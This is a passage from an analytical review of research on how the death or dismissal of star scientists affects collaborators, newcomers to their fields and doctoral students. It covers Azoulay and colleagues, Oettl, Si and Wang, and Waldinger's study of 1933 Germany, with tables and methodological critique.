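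The results for former trainees also changed from draft to draft. In 2007 Azoulay and colleagues found that trainees and other coauthors lost about the same amount of output. In 2008 they reported that trainees lost twice as much, and took this as evidence that trainees were more invested in the star's area. In the 2009 version trainees seem to lose less than other coauthors, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Because the results changed so much, we can learn very little about trainees from them. The steady decline in losses with career age is better evidence that junior people have more to lose.

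### Helpful stars, close teams and brokers

Some stars may help their colleagues much more than others do. *Reconceptualizing Stars* (Oettl, 2012) measures scientists' helpfulness separately from their productivity, using the acknowledgements in 50,541 articles in *The Journal of Immunology* to count how often other people thank them. A scientist counts as helpful after reaching the top 20% for acknowledgements in any year, and as productive after reaching the top 5% for both citations and impact-weighted papers.

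Oettl follows the coauthors of 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008 and of 149 similar immunologists who had not died. Oettl measures the coauthors' quality-adjusted output, excluding work with the deceased. Each estimate compares the effect of a death with that of the death of a scientist who was neither especially productive nor especially helpful.

| Type of scientist | Number who died | Coefficient | Standard error |
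|---|---|---|---|
| Productive and helpful ("all-star") | 35 | −0.175 | 0.059 |
| Helpful only ("maven") | 28 | −0.153 | 0.075 |
| Productive only ("lone wolf") | 17 | +0.077 | 0.069 |

Oettl finds that the death of a scientist who was both productive and helpful reduced coauthors' output by 16%, and the death of one who was only helpful reduced it by 14%. Scientists who were only productive had published about twice as many papers as those who were only helpful, but their coauthors' output did not fall after they died. It rose by about 12% when these coauthors are compared only with their own control group. The coauthors of helpful scientists published about as many papers as before, relative to the comparison group, so their losses were in quality.

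The kind of help seems to matter too. The additional loss was −0.168 (0.054) when the deceased had often been thanked for advice and criticism, −0.106 (0.052) for supplying materials such as cells and antibodies, and −0.045 (0.074) for technical assistance. Losing a good critic may do more harm because criticism is harder to replace than antibodies, which another laboratory can often supply.

I trust the general pattern more than Oettl's exact figures. He could not always tell sudden deaths from expected ones, and people may thank a colleague because the colleague is powerful. His standard errors are probably too small, because they treat each pair of scientists as independent, although one death affects dozens of coauthors at once and the result for merely productive scientists depends on only 17 deaths. Azoulay and colleagues allow for the dependence between coauthors by clustering their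 standard errors by star.

Even ordinary colleagues can be hard to replace. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study inventors who died young, most of whom were not stars. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less and had 15% fewer citation-weighted patents. The losses were mainly in close-knit teams, and partnerships became more valuable the more their members had worked together. In the life sciences, by contrast, frequent collaborators did not clearly lose more than occasional ones. Inventors may depend more on a particular team than professors who run their own laboratories do.

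A star may also be useful as a broker between researchers who would otherwise have little contact. Mohnen (2022), in *Stars and Brokers*, uses deaths among medical scientists to study how spillovers depend on a scientist's position in the coauthor network. Azoulay and colleagues tested network position and found no clear effect, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an additional loss of about 11% for coauthors of the best-connected stars. If brokerage is what matters, a star could do much of it from another city by introducing researchers to each other.

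### How close the collaborators' expertise was

In *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, Si and Wang (2026) examine topic overlap in more detail. They searched publication records for productive life scientists whose output had suddenly stopped, then used obituaries and similar sources to confirm which had died unexpectedly. This left 63 stars who died between 1995 and 2008 and 9,006 coauthors, forming 9,263 star-coauthor pairs. Every coauthor had also published without the star, a condition meant to exclude students.

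Si and Wang measure the distance between two researchers by the journals in which they publish. Two journals are close if they tend to cite the same journals. The distance between two researchers is the average distance between the journals of their papers, excluding papers they wrote together. It runs from 0 for identical citation patterns to 1 for unrelated ones. They call the nearest 40% of coauthors close, the next 45% middle and the farthest 15% distant.

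The next table compares the close and distant groups with the middle group, with standard errors in brackets.

| Coauthors' yearly output | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | −0.118 (0.044) | −0.145 (0.047) |
| Papers weighted by journal impact factor | −0.202 (0.068) | −0.036 (0.061) |
| Papers in the top half by citations | −0.143 (0.041) | −0.103 (0.051) |
| Papers in the top 15% by citations | −0.112 (0.040) | −0.040 (0.057) |

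After a star's death, close coauthors' output fell on every measure, including an 18% drop in impact-weighted output. Coauthors in the middle group had no measurable loss. Distant coauthors published about 13% fewer papers, but their output of highly cited work did not clearly change. These results hardly change when papers written with the star are excluded.

Si and Wang explain this with a model in which a star contributes both shared knowledge and skills that the coauthor lacks. If *d* is the distance between them, the loss when the star dies is

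L(*d*) = *a*(1 − *d*)^α + *b* × *d*^β

where *a* is the importance of shared knowledge and *b* is the importance of missing skills. Suppose α and β are both 2, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4. The loss is then 0.60 for the closest possible pair, 0.24 at a distance of 0.6 and 0.40 for the most distant pair. For quality, Si and Wang assume that *b* is close to zero, so the loss simply declines with distance. The U-shape depends on their assumption that α and β exceed 1. If both equalled 1, the formula would give a straight line. The model is a possible explanation of the results, but the results are not strong evidence for the model.

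The U-shape is also uncertain. Si and Wang chose their three groups after plotting the data, although they report that other cutoffs give similar results. A formal test could not reject an effect that only rises or only falls with distance (p = 0.16). When they followed the distant group alone for ten years, they found no change distinguishable from zero.

The losses among close coauthors are more robust in some ways. They remain when Si and Wang leave out any one of the 63 scientists, and they are consistent with the earlier result on topic overlap. But they mostly disappear under three other measures of distance. Si and Wang argue that those measures put many pairs in the wrong group, and they show that such errors would shrink the estimates by about the amount observed.

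They also compare pairs who worked at the same institution, about 10% of the total, with pairs who did not. Among pairs at different institutions, close coauthors lost on all four measures, much as in the full sample. Among pairs at the same institution, close coauthors had no clear loss relative to the middle group, while distant coauthors had very large losses, with coefficients between −0.33 and −0.46.

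Si and Wang suggest that local coauthors in the star's specialty had competed with the star for laboratory space, students and internal grants, and that the death freed some of these resources. A star with very different expertise would have been harder for local coauthors to replace. If this is right, co-location may have made no difference on average because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out.

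So far this is only a suggestion. There were fewer than 200 distant pairs at the same institution. Si and Wang ran 56 tests of whether effects differed between types of coauthor, and three were significant at the 5% level, about what chance would produce. They reply that all three concern the institutional split and have the signs their explanation predicts. That is a fair point, but they proposed the explanation after seeing the pattern.

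Azoulay and colleagues found that the most distinguished coauthors were almost unaffected, whereas in Si and Wang's data the most-cited tenth lost more than others. Si and Wang point out that people chosen for exceptional past success often do less well afterwards anyway, which could explain their result.

### Is losing a star the reverse of gaining one?

Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that a full account would include the benefits others received while the star was alive, but they can think of no experiment, natural or otherwise, that would measure those benefits.

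The output collaborators lose when a star dies could be much smaller than what they gained from the star, because they keep what they have learned. Suppose a researcher produces 100 units of work a year. A star teaches the researcher skills that add 10 units a year, and keeps supplying ideas that add another 6. Output rises to 116 while the star is there, then falls to 110 after the star dies. The drop is only 6, although the star had added 16. This matters most for junior researchers, if they mainly get training from a star.

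The loss from a star's death could also be larger than the gain from a star's arrival. A sudden death interrupts projects and grant applications, and an arrival has no equivalent benefit. The much smaller effect of expected deaths suggests that this disruption matters. The average collaboration in the study had begun eleven years before the death, while a newly hired star and nearby colleagues start with no shared experience. Collaborators also choose each other, so the partnerships a death ends are probably better matched than those a hire would create.

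I think the most important difference is that a death removes the star from science, while a hire only moves the star. If a researcher in Boston already benefits from the ideas of a star in San Francisco, bringing the star to Boston may add little. The 5 to 8% loss measures the value of having the star as a collaborator anywhere. The value of having the star nearby is closer to the difference between the losses of local and distant coauthors, which was about zero, though this could understate it for the reasons Azoulay and colleagues give.

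Outsiders may enter a field after a star dies, so even a correct estimate of what collaborators lose would not measure the net loss to science. The estimate would also omit the research time that, as Azoulay and colleagues note, stars may give up to mentor people. A newly hired star who spends mentoring time on new colleagues will have less of it for old ones.

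## Deaths of star scientists and newcomers to their fields

Collaborators produce less after a star dies, but they write only a small share of the papers in the star's field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examine how the field's other researchers respond. The title alludes to physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Earlier tests had found little sign that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Azoulay and colleagues suspected that individual stars have more influence over ordinary research, where no discovery is so plainly right that scientists would suffer for resisting it.

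### How the study defines a field

The study covers 452 life scientists in the United States who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They come from a pool of 12,935 stars, chosen by nearly the same criteria as in *Superstar Extinction*. Their median age at death was 61. At least 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly. Unlike the final sample in the earlier study, this one therefore includes many deaths that colleagues could have foreseen.

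Azoulay and colleagues began with the papers from each star's last five years that listed the star as last author, a position that normally goes to the head of the laboratory. PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, can list the articles most closely related to a given paper by comparing subject headings and the words in titles and abstracts. They counted each of the star's papers, together with its related articles, as one subfield. The lists do not depend on citations or coauthorship.

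For example, the yeast geneticist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, was the last author of 12 papers between 1998 and 2002, so he has 12 subfields. One begins with a paper in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores, for which PubMed lists 72 related articles. These subfields are much narrower than what most scientists would call a field. The 452 stars have 3,076 subfields, and half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star share no articles.

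To find controls, Azoulay and colleagues looked for papers from the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. Herskowitz's yeast paper has ten such matches, including one on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The matched papers generate 31,142 control subfields, each of which takes on the date of death of the star it is matched with. The main equation is

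expected papers per year = exp(β₀ + β₁ × after death + β₂ × after death × star died + subfield-age effect + year effect + subfield effect)

β₁ measures any change that both groups share around that date, and β₂ measures the additional change in subfields whose star actually died. The age effect is necessary because activity in these subfields peaks around the time of the star's paper and then declines, whether or not anyone dies. When Azoulay and colleagues report that newcomers' output rose, they mean that it declined more slowly than in the control subfields.

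### What happens after a death

A collaborator is anyone who had published with the star before the star died. The counts leave out the star's own papers. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Work in the subfield by | Papers | Change | NIH grants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −0.232 (0.057) | −20.7% | −0.265 (0.076) | −23.3% |
| Non-collaborators | 0.082 (0.029) | +8.6% | 0.110 (0.033) | +11.6% |
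| Everyone | 0.051 (0.029) | +5.2% | 0.046 (0.035) | +4.7% |

Collaborators' losses are much larger in this study than the 5 to 8% in *Superstar Extinction*, probably because a collaborator's switch to another topic counts as a loss here. Both effects grow over time.

A star's collaborators write about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield. For every 100 papers the subfield would otherwise have produced, collaborators write about 2 fewer after the star dies, and everyone else writes about 8 more. The net gain is hard to distinguish from zero, and it excludes the papers the star would have written. Stars wrote or co-wrote about 15% of the papers in their subfields, so total output, including theirs, may well have fallen.

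The stronger result concerns quality. Azoulay and colleagues ranked non-collaborators' papers by citations against all biomedical papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Coefficient | Change in number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 (0.036) | −3% |
| Second quarter | 0.008 (0.033) | +1% |
| Third quarter | 0.031 (0.032) | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 (0.035) | +13% |
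| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 (0.049) | +26% |
| Top 1% | 0.320 (0.081) | +38% |

The additional papers deal with the subfield's central topics but draw on different literature. The number of papers citing no earlier work in the subfield rose by about 14%, while the number citing such work did not rise. Papers that did not cite the star increased by 16%, compared with 8% for those that did.

Most of the growth came from outsiders, not from the star's competitors as Azoulay and colleagues had expected. Scientists who had never published in any of the star's subfields wrote 12% more papers there, while those who already did a substantial part of their work there wrote no more than before. The result fits Planck's remark only in part, because few of the outsiders were beginners and the new ideas came mainly from people with careers in other areas. Some of them later became eminent, and papers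 by future members of the National Academies or future Howard Hughes investigators increased by 23%.

The 8.6% figure is less certain than the shift towards highly cited work. In the online appendix, Azoulay and colleagues analyse sudden and expected deaths separately. The coefficient for all papers by non-collaborators is 0.128 (0.038) after expected deaths but only 0.026 (0.048) after sudden ones, which are the better natural experiment. The difference could be due to chance. After sudden deaths, however, papers in the top 1% by citations still increased by 36%, while the least-cited papers seem to have become rarer. A sudden death may therefore improve outsiders' contributions without clearly increasing their number.

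The overall figure also depends on the method. With one randomly chosen control per subfield instead of about ten, it falls to 5% and is no longer statistically significant. When Azoulay and colleagues combine all of a star's subfields into one, it rises to 28%.

### Why outsiders stayed away

Hardly any of these stars had the formal power to keep outsiders out by rejecting their papers or grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited journals, and leaving out these six barely changes the results. Stars without such posts could still have used informal influence, such as refereeing papers anonymously or criticising newcomers at conferences.

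Azoulay and colleagues think it more likely that outsiders don't want to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of stars with above-median citations, compared with 4% for other stars, and by 18% after the deaths of stars with above-median funding, compared with 1%. But the coefficient is only 0.032 (standard error 0.052) for members of the National Academies and Howard Hughes investigators, whom they call the "elite of the elite". If fame deterred outsiders, the effect should be large in this group. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect, but it doesn't support the explanation.

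The people a star leaves behind may also discourage newcomers. Azoulay and colleagues test this in several ways:

- A field is intellectually coherent if its articles are very similar in topic, or if they mostly cite each other.
- It is socially close-knit if two scientists who have each written with a third have usually written with each other too.
- The star's collaborators may have indirect control through seats on NIH panels, influence at journals (estimated from the number of editorials they write) or a large share of the field's NIH grants.

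They split the subfields at the median of each measure and estimate the increase in outsiders' papers in each half. If these barriers matter, the increase should be larger where the barrier is weak. The main results cover only stars with above-median citations, and the appendix repeats the analysis for the others.

| Possible barrier | Highly cited stars: weak barrier | Highly cited stars: strong barrier | Less cited stars: weak barrier | Less cited stars: strong barrier |
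|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar topics | 0.202 | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Citations within the field | 0.161 | 0.096 | −0.021 | 0.128 |
| Close-knit coauthors | 0.129 | 0.064 | −0.018 | 0.052 |
| Collaborators' editorials | 0.147 | 0.086 | −0.041 | 0.072 |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | 0.134 | −0.078 | −0.003 | 0.149 |
| Collaborators' share of grants | 0.174 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.055 |

For highly cited stars, all six comparisons go in the expected direction. Azoulay and colleagues call the evidence on coherence tentative, because the differences between the two halves are not statistically significant. For less cited stars, five of the six comparisons go in the opposite direction. If these stars never deterred anyone, barriers around their fields would have no deterrent effect to preserve, which would explain an absence of differences but not a reversal. The reversals may be noise.

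Azoulay and colleagues also caution that these comparisons are correlations. The deaths were outside anyone's control, but fields were not randomly assigned to be close-knit or open. A close-knit field might attract few outsiders because its methods take years to learn, for example. The study gives good evidence that strong work by outsiders increases after a star's death, but much weaker evidence about what had held it back.

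### A gain to colleagues and a gain to the field

A star can raise collaborators' output and discourage competing approaches at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a star's presence leads colleagues to write five more papers a year on a topic and deters outsiders from writing three. The university gains five papers, but the field gains only two. If the outsiders write their three papers on something else, science as a whole still gains five. Whether that is a good outcome depends on what the three papers would have contributed to each topic, which paper counts don't measure.

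The same problem can distort estimates of peer effects. If an economist compares a star's colleagues with other researchers on the same topic, and the star has discouraged those researchers, the colleagues will seem to have gained more than they did. Competition can have similar effects without deterrence, as when Soviet mathematicians crowded out some of their American rivals after 1992.

If outsiders avoid a topic because a star scientist works on it, they will probably still avoid it after the star moves to another university. Hiring a star may therefore help the star's new colleagues without making the field less open. The risk of deterring outsiders seems greater when a star takes up a new topic, or when funders concentrate a topic's grants on the star's circle.

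### Whether science gains or loses

Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions. They found that the total output of non-collaborators who had already worked in the star's subfields did not change after the death (the estimate for publications is 0.003, with a standard error of 0.060). They infer that the additional papers replaced work on other topics. This is plausible, but new entrants account for most of the increase, and the test leaves them out because selecting people by their later entry would bias the comparison. We therefore don't know how much other work the newcomers gave up, or how good it would have been.

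A star's control over a field may also have benefits. In a young field, shared assumptions and methods can help researchers build on each other's work. The prospect of leading a field may encourage scientists to take risks early in their careers. The study covers only the end of a star's career, when the discoveries that made the star famous may be decades old.

In the abstract of a 2018 draft, Azoulay and colleagues wrote that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", though they added that stars are probably not bad for science overall. The published abstract omits this judgement. Most of the effect comes from stars who died before 61, so the judgement is not a claim about old age. The deaths of these younger stars increased outsiders' papers by about 11%, compared with 1% for older stars. The effect also tended to be larger where the star's work was more up to date than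 that of others in the subfield.

### Later work and disputes

Later studies have tended to cite or reuse the result rather than replicate it. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) reuses the same subfields but includes the stars' deaths only as a control variable. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) overstates the 2019 study's finding by describing it as confirmation of Planck's claim. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that newcomers bring in new ideas without necessarily overturning old ones.

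Part of their evidence for that conclusion comes from a "disruption index", which is high when later papers cite an article without also citing its references. After a star's death, outsiders wrote more papers with middling scores, but the coefficient for the most disruptive 5% of papers was close to zero, at 0.002 (0.041).

This kind of index drew criticism in 2026, after Haochuan Cui and colleagues used one in *Science* to argue that scientists become less disruptive as they age. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object that a paper can get a positive score from just three later articles. Iraq and Nigeria have the highest shares of papers with positive scores in Cui's data, which would make them the most disruptive countries by that measure. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) had already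 called for reconsidering the index as a measure of creativity.

If these critics are right, we can't use the index to judge whether newcomers overturn a dead star's ideas. The main results of the 2019 study don't depend on the index, because they are based on counts of papers, grants and citations. But citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since an outsider's paper may be cited more partly because it has readers in two fields.

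Cui and colleagues also argued that the end of mandatory retirement for professors in the United States in 1994 led American scientists to cite older literature. Larrègue and Gingras found that the average age of references had been rising in both Britain and the United States since well before 1994, with no visible break that year. Even a sound result about retirement would be a poor test of the 2019 findings, because retired stars can still publish, referee papers and discourage outsiders.

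## The 1933 dismissals and doctoral students in German mathematics

The studies of star deaths follow established faculty, so they reveal little about people still in training. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studies doctoral students in mathematics whose universities lost professors after the Nazi government came to power. He finds that students in departments that lost highly cited mathematicians had much weaker careers.

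### The law and its victims

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after seizing power, the Nazi government introduced its Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most German professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university teachers who were not. Paragraph 3 forced people "not of Aryan descent" into retirement. Anyone with a Jewish parent or grandparent counted as non-Aryan, including baptised Christians. Paragraph 4 allowed the government to dismiss anyone whose political past cast doubt on their loyalty, and the government expelled all members of the Communist Party.

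Paragraph 3 exempted people who had been in service since 1 August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. Many of them left anyway, including Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician in Berlin. Most of those who stayed lost their posts two years later, when the Reich citizenship laws of 1935 ended the exemptions.

A count published in 1937 found 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of German university researchers. Waldinger counts 41 dismissals among 224 mathematics professors in those two years and another 11 by 1940. He uses "professor" for anyone with the right to lecture, including those at the lowest rank, Privatdozent. Jews made up about 0.7% of the German population, but the historian Reinhard Siegmund-Schultze estimates that 79% of the dismissed mathematicians were Jewish.

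The dismissed mathematicians were younger than those who stayed, and other mathematicians cited their work far more.

| Mathematics professors | Stayed | Dismissed 1933–34 | Dismissed as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 183 | 41 | 18.3% |
| Average age in 1933 | 50 | 43 | |
| Papers per year in leading journals, 1925–32 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 31.1% |
| Citation-weighted papers per year, 1925–32 | 0.93 | 3.71 | 46.8% |

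Göttingen and Berlin, the two leading departments, had some of the worst losses. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin 5 of its 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none. Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler's Germany* gives a higher figure for Göttingen, 18 mathematicians who left or were driven out in 1933, presumably because it includes people without the right to lecture or people who resigned for other reasons. In a famous story, whose details vary, the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked the Göttingen mathematician David Hilbert at a banquet how mathematics there was faring without Jewish influence. Hilbert replied that there was really no mathematics there any more.

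Aid organisations formed quickly to find posts abroad for the dismissed scholars. William Beveridge, the director of the London School of Economics, set up the Academic Assistance Council in April 1933, and an American committee followed the same year. Well-known mathematicians often found posts without such help, but older and less famous ones struggled. Many first took temporary jobs elsewhere in Europe, and some had to flee again when the German army invaded. The largest group settled in the United States, and economists have used their arrival there as a second natural experiment. Others went to England, Turkey and Palestine. Most of the few who never left Germany died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

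Most of the dismissed professors emigrated almost at once, so they could hardly go on supervising students, even unofficially. The universities were also slow to replace them, because the law had formally retired the professors who held chairs and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a new salary for the same post. Most of the vacancies lasted for years, and the affected departments were still depleted in 1938, when the study ends.

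### Measuring the quality of a department

The mathematician and historian Renate Tobies searched university archives to compile short biographies of everyone who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Waldinger uses 690 of these students. On average they were 27 when they received the degree, after four or five years of courses and about three years of work on a thesis. Research was not the obvious next step, and about half also qualified as high school teachers.

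He scores each professor by citation-weighted papers per year from 1925 to 1932. In his example, a mathematician who wrote two papers in those eight years, cited 10 and 6 times, scores (10 + 6)/8 = 2. A department's quality is the average score of its professors, so a department with three professors who score 1, 2 and 3 has a quality of 2.

Each professor's score is fixed, so a department's average quality changes only when someone joins or leaves. The average falls to 1.5 if the professor with a score of 3 leaves, and rises to 2.5 if the one with a score of 1 leaves, even though nobody's teaching has improved. Of the 18 departments that lost anyone, the dismissals raised average quality at 10, because the people who left had fewer citations than their colleagues, and lowered it at only seven. Average quality fell by more than half at Göttingen, Berlin and Breslau, so the evidence on what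 happens when a department loses its best people depends heavily on a few departments.

The main equation is

outcome = β₁ + β₂ × faculty quality + β₃ × student–faculty ratio + β₄ × female + β₅ × foreign + cohort effect + department effect + error

where the outcome is, for example, 1 if the student published the dissertation in a top journal and 0 otherwise. The last two effects are fixed effects for each year's graduates and for each department. The cohort effects account for nationwide changes such as the fall in enrolment in the 1930s, which graduate unemployment and the small birth cohorts of the First World War helped to cause.

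Sorting could still make the estimate too large if rising departments attracted both better professors and better students. Citations are also a crude measure of how much a professor helps a student, and such errors usually make an estimate too small. Waldinger therefore uses two effects of the dismissals as instrumental variables: the fall in faculty quality and the rise in the student–faculty ratio.

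The dismissals fell mostly on large, strong departments, but the method requires only parallel trends, not equal starting points. He checks the years before 1933 in several ways and finds no sign that the trends differed.

### What students lost

The estimates below are for an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality, a measure of how widely quality typically varied.

| Outcome for the student | Average | Effect of one standard deviation |
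|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Work ever cited | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is a little over half of the average rate. Out of 100 typical students, about 37 instead of 24 would publish the dissertation in a top journal, and about 29 instead of 19 would become full professors. Lifetime citations cover articles in mathematics journals from the year before the doctorate until thirty years after it. Only 3% of the students received more than 100 citations and 70% received none, so a few famous people could have produced the result for average citations, but not the increase in the share of students who received any citations.

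Raising faculty quality by one standard deviation would have improved students' outcomes by about as much as the gap between the ten best departments and the rest. At the ten best, 29.5% of students published in a top journal, compared with 18.3% elsewhere, and 25.0% became full professors, compared with 12.1%. Much of the advantage of studying at a strong department therefore seems to have come from its faculty, and not just from its ability to attract strong students. How much depends on how many standard deviations of faculty quality separated the two groups.

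Who the professors were seems to have mattered more than how many there were. Waldinger told Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) that his results ruled out the possibility that students suffered merely because fewer professors remained to teach them. The students of highly cited professors suffered most. The results do not show that a star can supervise any number of people equally well, because the student–faculty ratio is a poor guide to how many doctoral students were competing for one supervisor's time. The ratio counts all the mathematics students in a department, and only about 8% of mathematics students ever took a doctorate.

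In the same interview, Waldinger argued that countries should build large doctoral programmes at a small number of excellent universities. His estimates support sending more students to the departments with the best faculty, but they give weaker support for gathering the best professors in large departments. Suppose a star's arrival raises average faculty quality by 1 in a department with 10 professors and 20 students. In a department twice that size, the star raises the average by only about 0.5, but for twice as many students, so the total benefit is about the same. Moving the star helps if the new department has more doctoral students per professor, but the benefit then depends heavily on whether professors can still supervise well with more students.

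### Other ways the dismissals could have harmed students

A student whose supervisor was dismissed halfway through a thesis had to find a new supervisor and perhaps a new topic. The change would have been harmful even if the new supervisor had been just as good. The estimates would therefore partly measure disruption and exaggerate the value of working with eminent people.

Disruption alone, however, would predict serious harm to students at Aachen, which lost three of its seven professors, and at Kiel, which lost two of its five, even though average faculty quality rose at both. It also would not explain why the students of highly cited professors fared worst. These students may have had more to lose from an interruption, so the argument is not conclusive, but it makes disruption an unlikely explanation for most of the effect.

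Timing also matters because a thesis took about three years. Someone who graduated in 1935 had probably begun under the old faculty, while most of those who graduated in 1938 began after the dismissals and so did not lose a supervisor. For these later students, the comparison is between having eminent teachers and never having had them. This is closer to measuring the effect of a star's arrival than any of the studies of deaths, where collaborators keep what they have already learned. The headline estimates combine both groups of students.

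The department averages also combine the loss of a supervisor with the loss of other staff, so they cannot show how much of the damage came from each. Göttingen's students lost their own supervisors and, in many cases, other lecturers and examiners in the department. The finding about highly cited supervisors suggests that the personal tie to a supervisor was important, but such supervisors worked mainly in the departments that lost the most in other ways.

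A more serious difficulty is that students could change universities. The average doctoral student had done so once, and about 30% had done so at least twice. Before 1933 the best students from lesser universities often transferred to Göttingen or Berlin, and afterwards they had less reason to. Later cohorts at those two universities may therefore have been less able when they arrived, which the department effects would not capture. In some versions of the analysis Waldinger controls for the father's occupation, but this is missing for about 30% of students and is a poor measure of mathematical talent. Some of the estimated effect could therefore be sorting. A university may benefit as much from a star who attracts good students as from one who trains them well, but mathematics as a whole gains only from the training.

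The data also leave out students who never finished their doctorates. If the weakest students in the damaged departments gave up, the estimates would understate the harm, because the remaining students would be stronger on average. If the strongest students followed their supervisors abroad, the estimates would overstate it.

Jewish students are a special case of this problem, because they may have clustered in departments with Jewish professors and then had to abandon careers in Germany for reasons unrelated to their training. A law of 25 April 1933 limited Jews to 1.5% of new students, and from April 1937 they could no longer receive doctorates. The number of Jewish doctoral students in mathematics held steady until 1934 and reached zero in 1938. Waldinger infers from the earlier numbers that about four a year left the German system in the later part of the period. His records do not include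 religion, so he treats every student who emigrated between 1933 and 1945 as Jewish. This misses Jews who could not emigrate and includes some political refugees. The results do not change when he leaves out the emigrants, and with such small numbers a few misclassified students should not matter much.

Officials who made appointments in the Nazi period may also have distrusted people who had trained under Jewish or left-wing professors. Cohort effects do not remove a handicap that applied only to those students, so the result for full professorships may partly reflect political discrimination. Citations are less exposed to this problem because they could come from any country and, for someone who graduated in 1938, most of the thirty years covered came after the war. But a mathematician who missed a university post in the 1930s may never again have had much time for research, so the citation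 results may also be affected.

The estimates also do not separate the effects of teaching from those of patronage. According to Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, an article based on an interview with Waldinger, students who lacked accomplished mentors missed opportunities to publish and to make personal contacts, among other things. A letter from an eminent supervisor might help a student publish a good dissertation in a top journal or obtain a chair. Patronage could therefore explain part of the 10-point effect on professorships, since the number of chairs was limited and a student who obtained one may have displaced another. The increase in the share of students whose work others cited is harder to explain by patronage alone.

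### Trainees in other fields

The closest comparison for the effects of gaining good training, rather than losing it, is a study of American doctors. During the Vietnam War, young physicians facing the draft could apply to the NIH's Associate Training Programs, which gave them a short but intense period of research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studies 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975. It compares participants, mockingly nicknamed the "Yellow Berets", with similar applicants who passed the first screening but did not get a place.

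Azoulay and colleagues find that participants were twice as likely to choose a career in research. *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they also published more and won more grants. The design is weaker than Waldinger's because the NIH chose the participants, and its selectors may have seen promise that the records do not show. Comparing participants with other applicants who had passed a first screening reduces this problem but does not remove it. The study also measures the value of the whole programme, including its laboratories and the other trainees, rather than that of one distinguished mentor.

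Its most distinctive finding is that training at the NIH had a lasting influence on the direction of participants' research. Azoulay and colleagues describe a "translational" style, meaning research that connects the laboratory with the treatment of patients. Former trainees rose to leading positions in academic medicine, and their training became an informal model for physician-scientists elsewhere. If a mentor's approach is good, this influence is a benefit that paper counts don't measure. But it also allows a few influential places to make a whole field more alike, which may be a drawback because outsiders contribute so much after a star's death.

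Studies of individual supervisors are mostly correlational. Jan van Ours and Geert Ridder followed economics doctoral students at three Dutch universities and found that those with more research-active supervisors were less likely to drop out and more likely to finish. But active supervisors may have been able to choose the better students. Waldinger, who cites this work, considers his study the first to use a convincing outside event to estimate how a university's quality affects its doctoral students.

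Results for undergraduates are less consistent, but undergraduates rarely work beside researchers, so there is no strong reason to expect the results to match. One of the more careful studies found that attending a more selective American college did not generally raise earnings, except for students from disadvantaged families. Another, by Scott Carrell and James West, found that students of senior and experienced professors did worse in the first course but better in later mathematics and science courses. Ranking the teachers by test results at the end of the first course would therefore have put them in the wrong order. Anyone who judges a senior researcher by what junior colleagues produce in the first year could make the same mistake.

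Age seems to matter in industry too. In the Clarivate interview, Waldinger mentions a colleague's research on patents, which found that the younger inventors are, the more they lose when a star leaves their team. The difference between junior and senior researchers was even larger in the German universities, where Waldinger found no comparable loss among the professors who stayed. He suggests that established scientists could rely on a professional network outside their own university, which most doctoral students did not yet have.

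## The dismissals, the professors who stayed and the long decline of departments

The professors who kept their posts after 1933 had lost colleagues and sometimes coauthors. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a working paper from 2008 published in a journal in 2012, Waldinger finds no sign that their own research suffered, even when the colleagues they lost were outstanding. In a later study, he finds that the departments that lost scientists were still producing less in 1980. Both findings can be true because a department's output can fall for decades without any one professor publishing less.

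### Three circles of colleagues

Waldinger used published lists of lectures to work out who taught physics, chemistry and mathematics at the 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938. At the start of 1933 there were 287 physicists, 466 chemists and the 224 mathematicians from the doctoral study. Within two years the government had dismissed 39 of the physicists and 61 of the chemists. The dismissed physicists made up 14% of the total but had produced 39% of the citation-weighted output. For chemists the figures were 13% and 19%. Losses varied a lot even within one university. Göttingen lost most of its mathematicians and nine of its 21 physicists, but none of its chemists.

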